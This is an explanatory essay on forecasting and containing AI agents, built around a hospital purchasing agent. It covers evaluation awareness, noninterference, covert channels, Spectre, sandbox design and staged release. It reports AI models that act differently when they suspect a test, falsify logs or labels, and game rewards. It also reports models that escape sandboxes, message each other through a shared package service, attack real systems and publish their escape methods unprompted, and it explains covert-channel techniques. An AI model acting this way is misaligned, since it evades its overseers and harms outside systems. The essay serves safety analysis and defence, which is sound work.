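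OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how such a change comes about. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's experience with the model inside the company shaped the safeguards for outside customers, including a system that monitors for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. Harm outside the company will therefore depend on the monitoring as well as on the model.

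The testers can reduce this problem with conditional forecasts. They might estimate how many wrong catheters will reach the wards if a clerk checks every order, and how many if nobody does. The hospital's reaction becomes part of the environment *E*, so the forecast remains valid whichever option the hospital chooses. This works less well for outsiders, because the testers can hardly list everything they might do in response. For example, a fraudster who learns that the agent rarely questions invoices below €500 may start sending such invoices.

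### How recognising a test breaks the inference

An agent can undermine a forecast it knows nothing about if it behaves better or worse when it takes its surroundings for a test. A replica of the hospital's interface could have realistic patients, prices and suppliers, but one giveaway, such as emails that always arrive exactly on the minute, might be enough to reveal the test. An exact copy would contain no giveaway, but the testers cannot be sure that their copy is exact.

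Let *q* be the share of simulated quarters that the agent takes for a test, *a* its failure rate in those quarters and *b* its failure rate in the rest. The failure rate in the replica is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If nothing in the real hospital looks like a test, the rate there is *b*. A thousand clean quarters put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate in the replica, but if the agent recognises 95% of them as tests, *b* could be as high as 6%. If it recognises all of them, they provide no evidence about *b*. More clean runs would lower the limit for the replica, but the testers could convert it into a limit for the hospital only if they knew *q*.

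A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. As OpenAI points out in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model may act carelessly because it believes that nothing in a toy environment matters.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it in the model's internal calculations or in what the model writes, but neither shows that the model behaves differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several relevant studies. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that models can often tell when they are being tested, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that this ability grows with model size. In 2026, Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities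 that vary independently.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and measured the gap between recognising a test and saying so. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", and calculated the average difference in the model's internal state between the two versions. They used the direction of this difference as a probe to score how test-like other prompts were. They then applied the probe to real conversations and to questions from a test of honesty.

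At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models rarely mentioned a test. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read 3,000 of each model's answers to the honesty questions and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a prompt also correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test, at below 0.19 in every model and layer.

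In the two models whose training stages Heidari and colleagues could compare, the internal distinction between real conversations and honesty questions existed before the developers trained the models to follow instructions. It may partly reflect style, since the two kinds of text differ in many ways besides their purpose. Most readers can likewise recognize an exam question by how it is written, whether or not they act on that.

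Developers can also make a model aware of testing without intending to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) recounts a result from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. While OpenAI was training o3 to solve harder problems, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training included no alignment tests. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

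Schoen and Nitishinskaya prefer to measure "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, because models often mix up training and testing. In one of their tests, the model can falsify a log. Metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% at a late stage of o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released version, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing about the grading.

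Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the same ambiguity with Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor. In a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic warned that this improvement was hard to interpret, because other analyses suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Heidari and colleagues describe another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

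### Experiments that change awareness

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes how a model behaves, researchers have to change that awareness and keep the task the same. One method is steering, which adds a direction like Heidari and colleagues' probe to the model's internal state while it writes. When Heidari and colleagues steered three of their models towards the test-like side, the models mentioned tests more often. This shows the direction influences what a model says, but they did not measure whether the models behaved any better.

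Hua and colleagues did measure behaviour, in a 2025 experiment that *A Calibrated Instrument* also summarises. They first trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could then make it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal state, a technique called steering. This is good evidence that steering can uncover a hidden difference in behaviour, although the researchers had trained the difference in themselves and knew what to look for.

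Anthropic has tried the method on models without such a planted difference. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that inhibit the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. According to the digest of the later Claude Mythos Preview system card in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing this awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. The digest also reports a loose tendency for misbehaviour to rise with awareness across six kinds of steering, so models do not always behave well when they suspect a test.

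Evidence from what models say is mixed as well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's remarks about being tested had a causal effect on its rate of misconduct, but do not give the size of the effect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such remarks have little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models. Both findings could be right, since a remark may contribute to a decision in one model and only accompany it in another. For the hospital, the agent's silence about tests is therefore weak evidence that it behaves the same way everywhere, but a remark about a test does not prove that it is behaving differently.

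### Three tests of GPT-6 Astra

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much evaluation awareness complicates interpreting both good and bad results. In one test, a model gets a very difficult or impossible hacking task, with a system nearby that it has no permission to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never did.

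Critics doubt that this shows better alignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* calls the situation contrived and points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI's system card partly answers this. Astra seems to have reasoned in this test largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built. Sol often attacked the forbidden system even though it sometimes reasoned about a trap, so awareness alone does not explain good conduct, but it could still explain some of Astra's.

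Apollo Research tested an almost final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was in a test. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

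The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite difficulty, because its test found misconduct. It placed Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects unrelated to the exercise. An explicit ban on internet access reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it was rightly convinced that nothing was real.

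The institute sees reason for concern even in that case, because in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted out of bounds. A purchasing agent that empties only accounts it believes are fake is safe only if it is never wrong about which accounts are fake. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

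### Tests built from real use

Testers can address evaluation awareness directly by removing the signs that reveal a test. Invented scenarios are often too neat, so testers can start from real work instead, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI applied the same method to Astra, again with simulated tool replies, using 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex.

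A monitoring model flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell real continuations from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Sol is an older model than Astra, the one being tested, and Astra may notice things that Sol misses.

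Astra's reasoning suggests that some signs of the test remained. It showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight than the judge's choices because several models had done the original work. Metagaming, the broader measure, was almost equally common in the simulation and in real use. When the testers left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so remarks about tests do not explain its advantage. This check cannot rule out that a model recognized a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than that of earlier models.

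Realistic tests have thus reduced awareness of being tested to a fairly low level for ordinary office work, well below the 41% or more in Apollo's invented scenarios. The comparison is rough because the tasks and counting methods differ. OpenAI treats the result as an additional signal about risk inside the company and warns that outside customers use the model differently.

Steering can supplement realism when the testers have access to the model's internals, but a hospital that rents its agent from a vendor usually lacks that access. Steering can also damage the model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, one model returned empty answers at some steering strengths. Training a model not to mention tests is riskier still, because the model may only become better at avoiding detection, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn, and the testers would lose the sign that told them when to distrust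 a result.

Tests built from past work also include only the temptations that came up in that work. The hospital could replay last quarter's real emails to its agent, and the agent would have little reason to suspect a test. But if nobody sent a forged invoice last quarter, the testers would have to write one to tempt the agent, and the agent is probably most likely to recognise that email as a test.

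## What isolation guarantees without a forecast

Isolation can avoid the limits on forecasting because its guarantee is about the barrier, not the agent. An agent that recognises a test can make a forecast unreliable, but recognising the test does not help it cross a barrier that has no gap. If engineers can show that a particular barrier stops every program, they do not need to identify the harmful ones, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved no algorithm can always do. The engineers' proof would cover even a program like Antihydra, although nobody knows whether Antihydra halts.

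A reader of an early version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper objected that sandboxing only requires being sure that the program inside cannot send bits out, except perhaps through a defined channel, and that this is perfectly feasible. Another reader asked for a source. The objection does not refute the theorem, because Alfonseca and colleagues assumed perfect isolation and asked whether experts could ever safely end it. But the first reader is right that the theorem gives no reason to doubt isolation itself. No algorithm can determine for every conceivable barrier whether it leaks, since a software barrier is a program too, but engineers need only one barrier that is simple enough to be proved leak-free.

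### Noninterference

Engineers need a definition of "no effect on the outside" to prove that a barrier works. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave one in 1982 and called it noninterference. SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what is later visible to the second.

Suppose the agent's replica and a clerk's real stock program run on the same computer, which carries out commands one at a time and makes no random choices. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from the two of them. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the agent's commands, and let out(*w*) be everything the clerk sees. The agent does not interfere with the clerk if, for every sequence *w*,

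out(*w*) = out(purge(*w*))

For example, the clerk sets the glove stock to 300, the agent saves a 14-gigabyte file, and the clerk looks up the glove stock. The clerk sees 300, just as they would have without the agent's command. But if the clerk instead asks how much of the computer's 100-gigabyte disk is free, the answer is 86 gigabytes with the agent's command and 100 without it, so the agent does interfere. It could send a message to anyone who watches the free space, by filling the disk for a 1 and emptying it for a 0. Giving the agent and the clerk separate disks would close this channel.

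Nobody can try every sequence, but in 1984 Goguen and Meseguer showed how to prove the property one step at a time. The engineers sort the computer's possible states into groups that should look the same to the clerk, and then check three conditions:

- in any two states of the same group, each of the clerk's commands produces the same output;
- no command by the agent moves the computer into a different group;
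- each of the clerk's commands takes any two states of the same group to states that again share a group.

If all three hold, nothing the agent does can ever change what the clerk sees. The busy beaver deciders are based on the same kind of reasoning, which they apply to show that a machine never halts. The engineers have to know every command the computer accepts, but they don't need to know anything about the agent.

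Noninterference is harder to preserve than a ban on a particular act, because detecting a violation requires comparing two runs. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that properties of this kind tend to get lost when programmers turn a design into software step by step. For example, a design might not specify the order in which a program lists two files. A programmer who lists the latest one first has followed the design, but the clerk can now see which file the agent changed last.

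Complete noninterference would also prevent the agent from doing any work for the hospital. The hospital wants the agent to be able to influence the bank, but only through a payment filter. This arrangement fails Goguen and Meseguer's original condition, because removing the agent's commands changes what the bank sees. John Rushby's 1992 report *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* extends the definition to cover it. The proof then shows that every effect the agent has on the bank passes through the filter, but not whether the filter stops the right payments.

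### The confinement problem from 1973 to 2012

Engineers were worrying about leaks of this kind before they had a definition. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the person who called it. He had in mind a customer who gives confidential data to a program that belongs to somebody else. The program could leak the data in three ways:

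- through storage, such as a file that its owner can read later;
- through a legitimate message, such as the bill for the service, if the program hides the data in the amounts;
- through a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication at all.

Lampson's example of a covert channel was a program's effect on the computer's load. The program can calculate hard for one second to send a 1 and do nothing for one second to send a 0, while an accomplice measures how fast other programs run. At one bit per second, sending a 20-digit account number takes 67 seconds.

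A program that can call no other program is easy to confine, but Lampson considered this impractical. He therefore required that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined. Two years later, Steven Lipner concluded that closing the storage and legitimate channels slows a system only slightly, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow it unreasonably.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested developing smarter-than-human AI inside a "leakproof" simulated world, with no information passing in or out. He also saw that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because people could not look at it without letting information out. In 2012 Yampolskiy connected Chalmers's idea with Lampson's note. He defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI from exchanging information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation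 from the people in charge. Unlike Lampson's untrustworthy program, which contained only the tricks its owner had written into it, such an AI might look for new ones, including ways to persuade the person who reads its answers. Yampolskiy suggested restricting people to narrow questions with few possible answers.

### How much a useful answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, however clever the agent is. So 1,000 answers carry up to 1,000 bits, which is enough for a 125-character message or fifteen 20-digit account numbers.

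Engineers have to count everything the recipient can observe. If each answer may arrive at any second within a minute, its timing can carry up to 5.9 more bits, nearly six times as much as the answer itself. Holding every answer until the end of the minute closes this channel. Ordinary work can also carry hidden messages. If the agent may choose among ten suppliers for each order, each supplier can stand for a digit from 0 to 9, and 20 orders can give a 20-digit account number to anyone who sees them and knows the code.

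Limiting the number of bits in an answer limits how much the agent can communicate, but not how much harm the answer can do. A one-bit answer that wrongly calls a batch of drugs safe could kill patients. A choice among ten suppliers carries more than three bits, but may be harmless if the hospital has already checked all ten and fixed the quantity and price. The hospital can therefore get a guarantee without a forecast by making sure in advance that every permitted answer is acceptable, but it then loses any benefit from answers it did not foresee.

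OpenAI faced this trade-off with Codex, its coding agent. *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the default limits on the commands that Codex runs on a user's computer. The commands can change files in the project folder. They have no network access, which prevents direct uploads of private data but also stops Codex from downloading software it needs. They can read most other files, possibly including one that contains a password, because compilers and similar tools depend on those files. OpenAI acknowledges that harm remains possible within these limits. Codex could alter a tool in the project folder that the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox. The altered tool has the same role as the order list that a clerk copies into the hospital's purchasing system.

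Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Estimating the likelihood requires a forecast, but a boundary can cap the damage without one. In an example from Anthropic quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), passwords that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself. As agents become more useful, however, developers face more pressure to give them access beyond the boundary. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

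Some sandboxes apply this idea by giving the agent a meaningless placeholder instead of a password. A program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real password, but only in messages to approved addresses. The agent therefore cannot steal the password, though it can still misuse the account the password opens.

### What a proof of isolation assumes

The most thorough guarantees come from mathematical proof. A well-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls every other program's access to memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification, and in 2013 they added a proof of a form of noninterference. If the hospital ran the replica and the real stock program in separate compartments under seL4, with the right settings, the agent could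 not use the kernel's memory to pass data from one to the other.

The developers explicitly assume that the processor works as its manual describes, that nobody has tampered with it, that the computer's startup code is correct, and that devices cannot write to memory on their own. For the proof about leaks, they also assume that their model includes every relevant channel, though they acknowledge that it does not. The proof covers data that programs could store in the kernel, but not signals sent through timing.

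Such gaps can arise at any stage before the proof. *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 paper, lists four stages: identifying people's security needs, expressing them as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the system meets the requirement. Better mathematics helps mainly with verification.

In January 2018, researchers made public a flaw called Spectre, which showed how much a model can omit. Modern processors save time by working ahead, and a program can exploit this to learn data it has no permission to read:

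1. The processor reaches a check, such as whether a program may read a certain piece of data. It guesses the result and carries on while it waits.
2. If the guess turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results of this extra work, as its manual requires.
3. The extra work has meanwhile moved some data into the cache, a small and very fast memory, and the processor does not undo that.
4. The program measures how long its later reads take. Data in the cache arrives faster, and the program can work out the secret from the pattern of fast and slow reads.

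Spectre leaks data through timing, even though the processor behaves as its manual specifies. The manual defines the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, so a correct proof based on it could still miss the leak. Processors with this weakness had been on sale for about two decades before anyone published it. Spectre does not refute the proof about seL4, because seL4's developers had excluded timing, but it turned that known exception into a practical way to steal data.

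A covert channel out of a sandbox also requires a receiver watching for the signal. A lone agent in the hospital's replica has none, but if a vendor tests many agents at once on shared equipment, each agent can receive signals from the others.

### What got out in 2026

Agents at OpenAI communicated in roughly this way, though through an ordinary service rather than timing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced, behind controls that should have kept them off the internet. In July the models got past these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's internal research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main cause was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

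The agents had one permitted way out, a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's technical report describes three stages. In May, agents used the service to exchange messages. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then left the sandbox through another, previously unknown flaw in the same service. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

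The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) adds, in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, that OpenAI employees saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing. He writes that after the outage the company rebuilt the service but did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks, and that by 19 July agents had administrator rights on a research cluster.

Willison also quotes a statement about the incident from Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes. One of Modal's customers had left a page open that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes, and the agent used it. Modal says that its own isolation held. An intruder can therefore use a sandbox as a base even when the sandbox works as its makers intended.

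OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the testing partner as Irregular. The models were doing a standard hacking exercise, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access. They had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

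The testers had left out the barrier here, so no model had to break through one. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found the intrusions in six, about one in 23,500, according to figures Willison quotes. The earliest dated from April, so the intrusions had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. They targeted one company because its name matched a fictional name in the exercise. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it before automated scanners led to its removal about an hour later.

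With the barrier missing, the outcome depended on how each model judged its situation, and CyberScoop describes three different reactions. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet but decided it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In follow-up tests, Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, into a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. They did harm much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company calls concerning. They did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about what these results imply for real systems.

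CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, recounts an earlier case from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was running in a container meant to reach only a few services, and a simulated user asked it to break out and send a message. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

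Green mentions a milder case at Google, in which Gemini attacked some websites, and another at OpenAI in September. The OpenAI agent, which was in training, reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the service computers use to look up internet addresses. A lookup is supposed to return only an address, but the request travels to an outside server and can carry text, much as the bill in Lampson's example can carry information.

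### Badly built or too complex to trust

Some security experts blame carelessly built sandboxes. In a comment that Willison quotes, Thomas Ptacek argues that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way. He thinks the incident at OpenAI surprised people only because they assumed the company had better sandboxes.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, also maintains that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. Coder is a vendor in this market, so its chief executive has an interest in that conclusion. The article recommends a scale that grades each layer of a sandbox by how strongly it enforces its limits:

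| Grade | How the limit works |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces it |
| 1 | The program inside can ignore it |
| 2 | Software enforces it, but an operator could change the settings |
| 3 | The operating system's kernel enforces it, irreversibly once it is on |
| 4 | It is part of the structure of the sandbox |

The scale would help a hospital compare products. A grade shows what kind of mechanism enforces a limit, but that mechanism may still have an undiscovered flaw.

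Others doubt that ordinary sandboxes can be made strong enough, even with careful work. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a post by the security firm Trail of Bits about virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run inside a real one and which many engineers consider a strong form of isolation. The firm reports that GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out so often, and in such a way, that no doubt remained about the weakness of this isolation. It attributes the escapes to the amount of software the agent can reach, and adds that even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack.

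A flaw in ChatGPT supports this diagnosis, although people found it rather than an AI. ChatGPT shows small web pages inside a sandbox so that their code cannot reach the user's account. According to Willison's summary, researchers at Parameter Labs got around this in October 2026 by combining a weakness in the on-screen keyboard of a mathematics library with OpenAI's decision to trust scripts from YouTube. Each part had an innocent purpose, and a reviewer looking at either alone could easily have missed the danger.

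The incidents at Anthropic clearly favour the first explanation, since a closed connection would have prevented them. The one at OpenAI fits both. Its staff ignored a warning and left a known flaw unrepaired, but the agents got out through another flaw that nobody knew about. The result with virtual machines is the best evidence for the second explanation, because these were standard products. However, they were products with many features, so the result does not show that an agent could escape from a sandbox with almost none. Better builders would still face the trade-off, because a coding agent needs software packages, and every service that provides them is a large program that the agent can study for as long as its test lasts.

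Green is also concerned that agents in separate sandboxes can influence one another. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green points out that OpenAI's agents could leave one another instructions in the shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If the agents were people's personal AI assistants, and they exchanged instructions through email or shared documents, the same behavior could produce a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers. Green notes that OpenAI has evidence that models will pass on such self-copying instructions, although nobody has yet seen this outside a test.

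Under Lampson's 1973 rule, the package store also needed confinement, because it was a program that the confined agents could call. By Goguen and Meseguer's definition, the agents interfered with one another from the first message in May, long before any of them reached the internet.

The hospital's replica needs far fewer features than OpenAI's test environment. It doesn't need a package store, and its suppliers and bank are imitations on the same computer. But the hospital rents its agent, and the language model runs on the vendor's servers, so the replica needs at least one connection to the outside. The testers must make sure that only the model's inputs and replies can pass through it.

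## How sandboxes can be used within these limits

The hospital eventually has to connect the purchasing agent to real suppliers based on an imperfect forecast. It can make the forecast's errors matter less by forecasting only a short way ahead, limiting the damage a mistake can do, and giving the agent more freedom only as evidence from real work comes in.

### Short forecasts, renewed often

Weather services do not calculate a whole season's weather from one morning's measurements. They run a simulation a few hours ahead, compare the result with new measurements, correct the simulation and start again. If the simulation predicts a value *f* and somebody then measures *y*, the simplest correction replaces *f* with

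*f* + *K*(*y* − *f*), where *K* = *s*²/(*s*² + *r*²)

Here *s* is the typical error of the forecast and *r* the typical error of the measurement. Suppose the replica predicts 300 boxes of gloves for Friday, give or take 20, and a nurse counts 280, give or take 10. Then *K* is 0.8 and the corrected figure is 284, with a typical error of about 9 boxes.

If errors in the replica doubled every day, that error of 9 boxes would grow to 18 by Saturday and to more than 1,100 within a week. A hospital that counts its gloves and restarts the replica every day only has to deal with an error of 18 boxes. The restart also replaces the agent's simulated orders with its real ones, so it matters less that two runs of a language model soon diverge.

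A short forecast doesn't help when preventing the harm takes longer than the period the forecast covers. If an antidote takes 30 days to arrive, a one-week forecast of a shortage comes about three weeks too late.

OpenAI similarly renews its forecasts by replaying recent conversations through a model it has not yet released. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Fresh data seem to help, as forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, an older public collection of chats. However, the two sources also differ in other ways.

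OpenAI estimates that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If we count each of the agent's orders as one message, a failure at that rate would occur about once in 1,000 days at a single hospital, but ten times a day across 10,000 hospitals.

### Bounded and reversible actions

The bank's cap still lets the agent spend up to €1 million a day. The hospital can tighten the limit by restricting the agent to approved suppliers, list prices, and orders of no more than two weeks' normal use of any item. It also needs a monthly budget for each type of product, because the agent could otherwise place forty small orders for the wrong catheter. These limits hold even if the agent recognises tests or contains a backdoor, since they don't depend on what it tries to do.

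They also rule out some good decisions, such as buying from a new supplier during a shortage. And they limit only the effects that somebody thought of. For example, a cap on payments does not stop an agent that is allowed to write freely to suppliers from promising them things the hospital never agreed to.

Reversible actions help with harms nobody foresaw, because a hospital can undo an order that no rule prohibited. If its AI agent switches to latex gloves, the hospital can return them after the first nurse reports a rash, provided the supplier accepts returns. Someone has to notice the mistake and undo it before the action becomes final. If a bank holds payments for 48 hours and a clerk reviews them every day, the clerk sees every payment in time, but some will go through unreviewed over a long weekend when no clerk is working. Other actions are final immediately, such as sending an email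 that reveals a patient's illness.

AI developers rely on reversibility too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February, after the model began to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved version. A misaligned model's effects are harder to undo if other systems have already used its output. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, OpenAI therefore recommends that developers be able to trace every use of such a model, for example to generate data or grade other models.

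### Blocking unsafe actions while the agent works

Some limits depend on the situation. Letting the glove stock fall by 20 boxes is harmless when 500 are left but dangerous when 30 are. Engineers handle such cases with run-time enforcement, in which a separate program checks the system's state before each action and intervenes if necessary.

One version is shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2018 for systems that learn by trial and error. The designers write down the possible states, the actions available in each, and everything the environment might do in response. A computer then works out which actions to allow:

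1. Start with the set of all states that the safety rule permits.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

In every remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the system inside the set, and the shield allows only such actions. As with the busy beaver deciders, this doesn't require predicting the run.

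The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. It switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state which that controller couldn't keep safe, instead of filtering single actions. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the well-tested control laws of the older 747.

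The hospital could build a small version for its gloves, again assuming it uses at most 20 boxes a day and deliveries take at most seven days. The agent may order as it likes, but a short backup program counts the stock every morning. If fewer than 160 boxes are left and the program has no order of its own pending, it orders 400. There were at least 160 boxes the morning before, so at least 140 remain, which is enough for seven days. So as long as the agent cannot cancel the backup's orders, nothing it does can make the gloves run out.

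This guarantee avoids the problems of undecidability and chaos, since the engineers only have to verify a few lines of code and don't have to forecast demand. But it depends on the assumed limits, and the approach also needs a state that a program can measure and a safe fallback. Glove stocks meet both requirements, but a program can't measure how misleading an email to a supplier is, and no verified program can take over the negotiation.

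Developers use trained detectors where nobody can write an exact rule. During its tests, Anthropic now runs a detector that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It covers far more kinds of behaviour than a shield could, but it can miss some.

### A staged release

If the agent pays no forged invoices in 1,000 simulated quarters in the replica, the rule of three puts its rate of paying them at no more than 0.3% per quarter. Suppose the vendor then supplies 100 hospitals for one quarter, instead of thousands at once, and a clerk at each hospital approves every payment. The expected number of failures is at most 100 × 0.003 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one is at most 26%. If the clerks spot nine forgeries in ten, the expected number of hospitals that lose money falls to about 0.03.

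These figures are reliable only if the replica is accurate, but the pilot provides evidence that doesn't depend on it. If the agent never tries to pay a forged invoice in the 100 real quarters, the rule of three gives a bound of 3% from those quarters alone. That is ten times weaker than the simulated result, but it would hold even if the replica were badly wrong. If the vendor then supplied 1,000 hospitals, people who trust the replica would expect at most 3 failures, while people who trust only the real quarters would have to allow for 30.

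The same arithmetic limits how fast a release can grow on real evidence alone. After *n* clean quarters the bound is 3/*n*, so a next stage with *k* × *n* hospitals has at most 3*k* expected failures. To keep expected failures at or below 0.3, each stage can be at most a tenth as large as all the earlier ones together. Growing from 1,000 clean quarters to 10,000 would then take 25 stages, or more than six years. Few vendors would wait that long, and they can go faster if they rely on the replica, accept more failures or keep the clerks.

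A staged release does not work if a single failure is unacceptable. Suppose the agent orders a drug at ten times the right concentration, and nurses give it to patients. A pilot with up to a 26% chance of causing this would be indefensible, and lowering that bound to one in a million would take 300 million simulated quarters without a failure before the pilot. The hospital should instead keep orders for such drugs away from the agent, or have a verified program check every concentration against a list.

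Clean results also justify the next stage only if conditions stay the same, and growth changes them. Fraudsters have much more reason to study an agent that 10,000 hospitals use than one that 100 use. The hospitals that volunteer for a pilot may keep better records than the rest. And if the clerks stop checking every payment, the agent may detect the change, so how it behaves under supervision is weaker evidence of how it will behave without supervision.

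A limited release can reveal problems that a sandbox missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's staff saw new kinds of failure when they began using a model trained for long-running tasks. None of the tests before deployment had captured these failures. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and oversight, and then restored limited access.

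In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same logic to training by keeping its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. This approach assumes that a larger run will not produce kinds of behaviour that were absent from the smaller ones.

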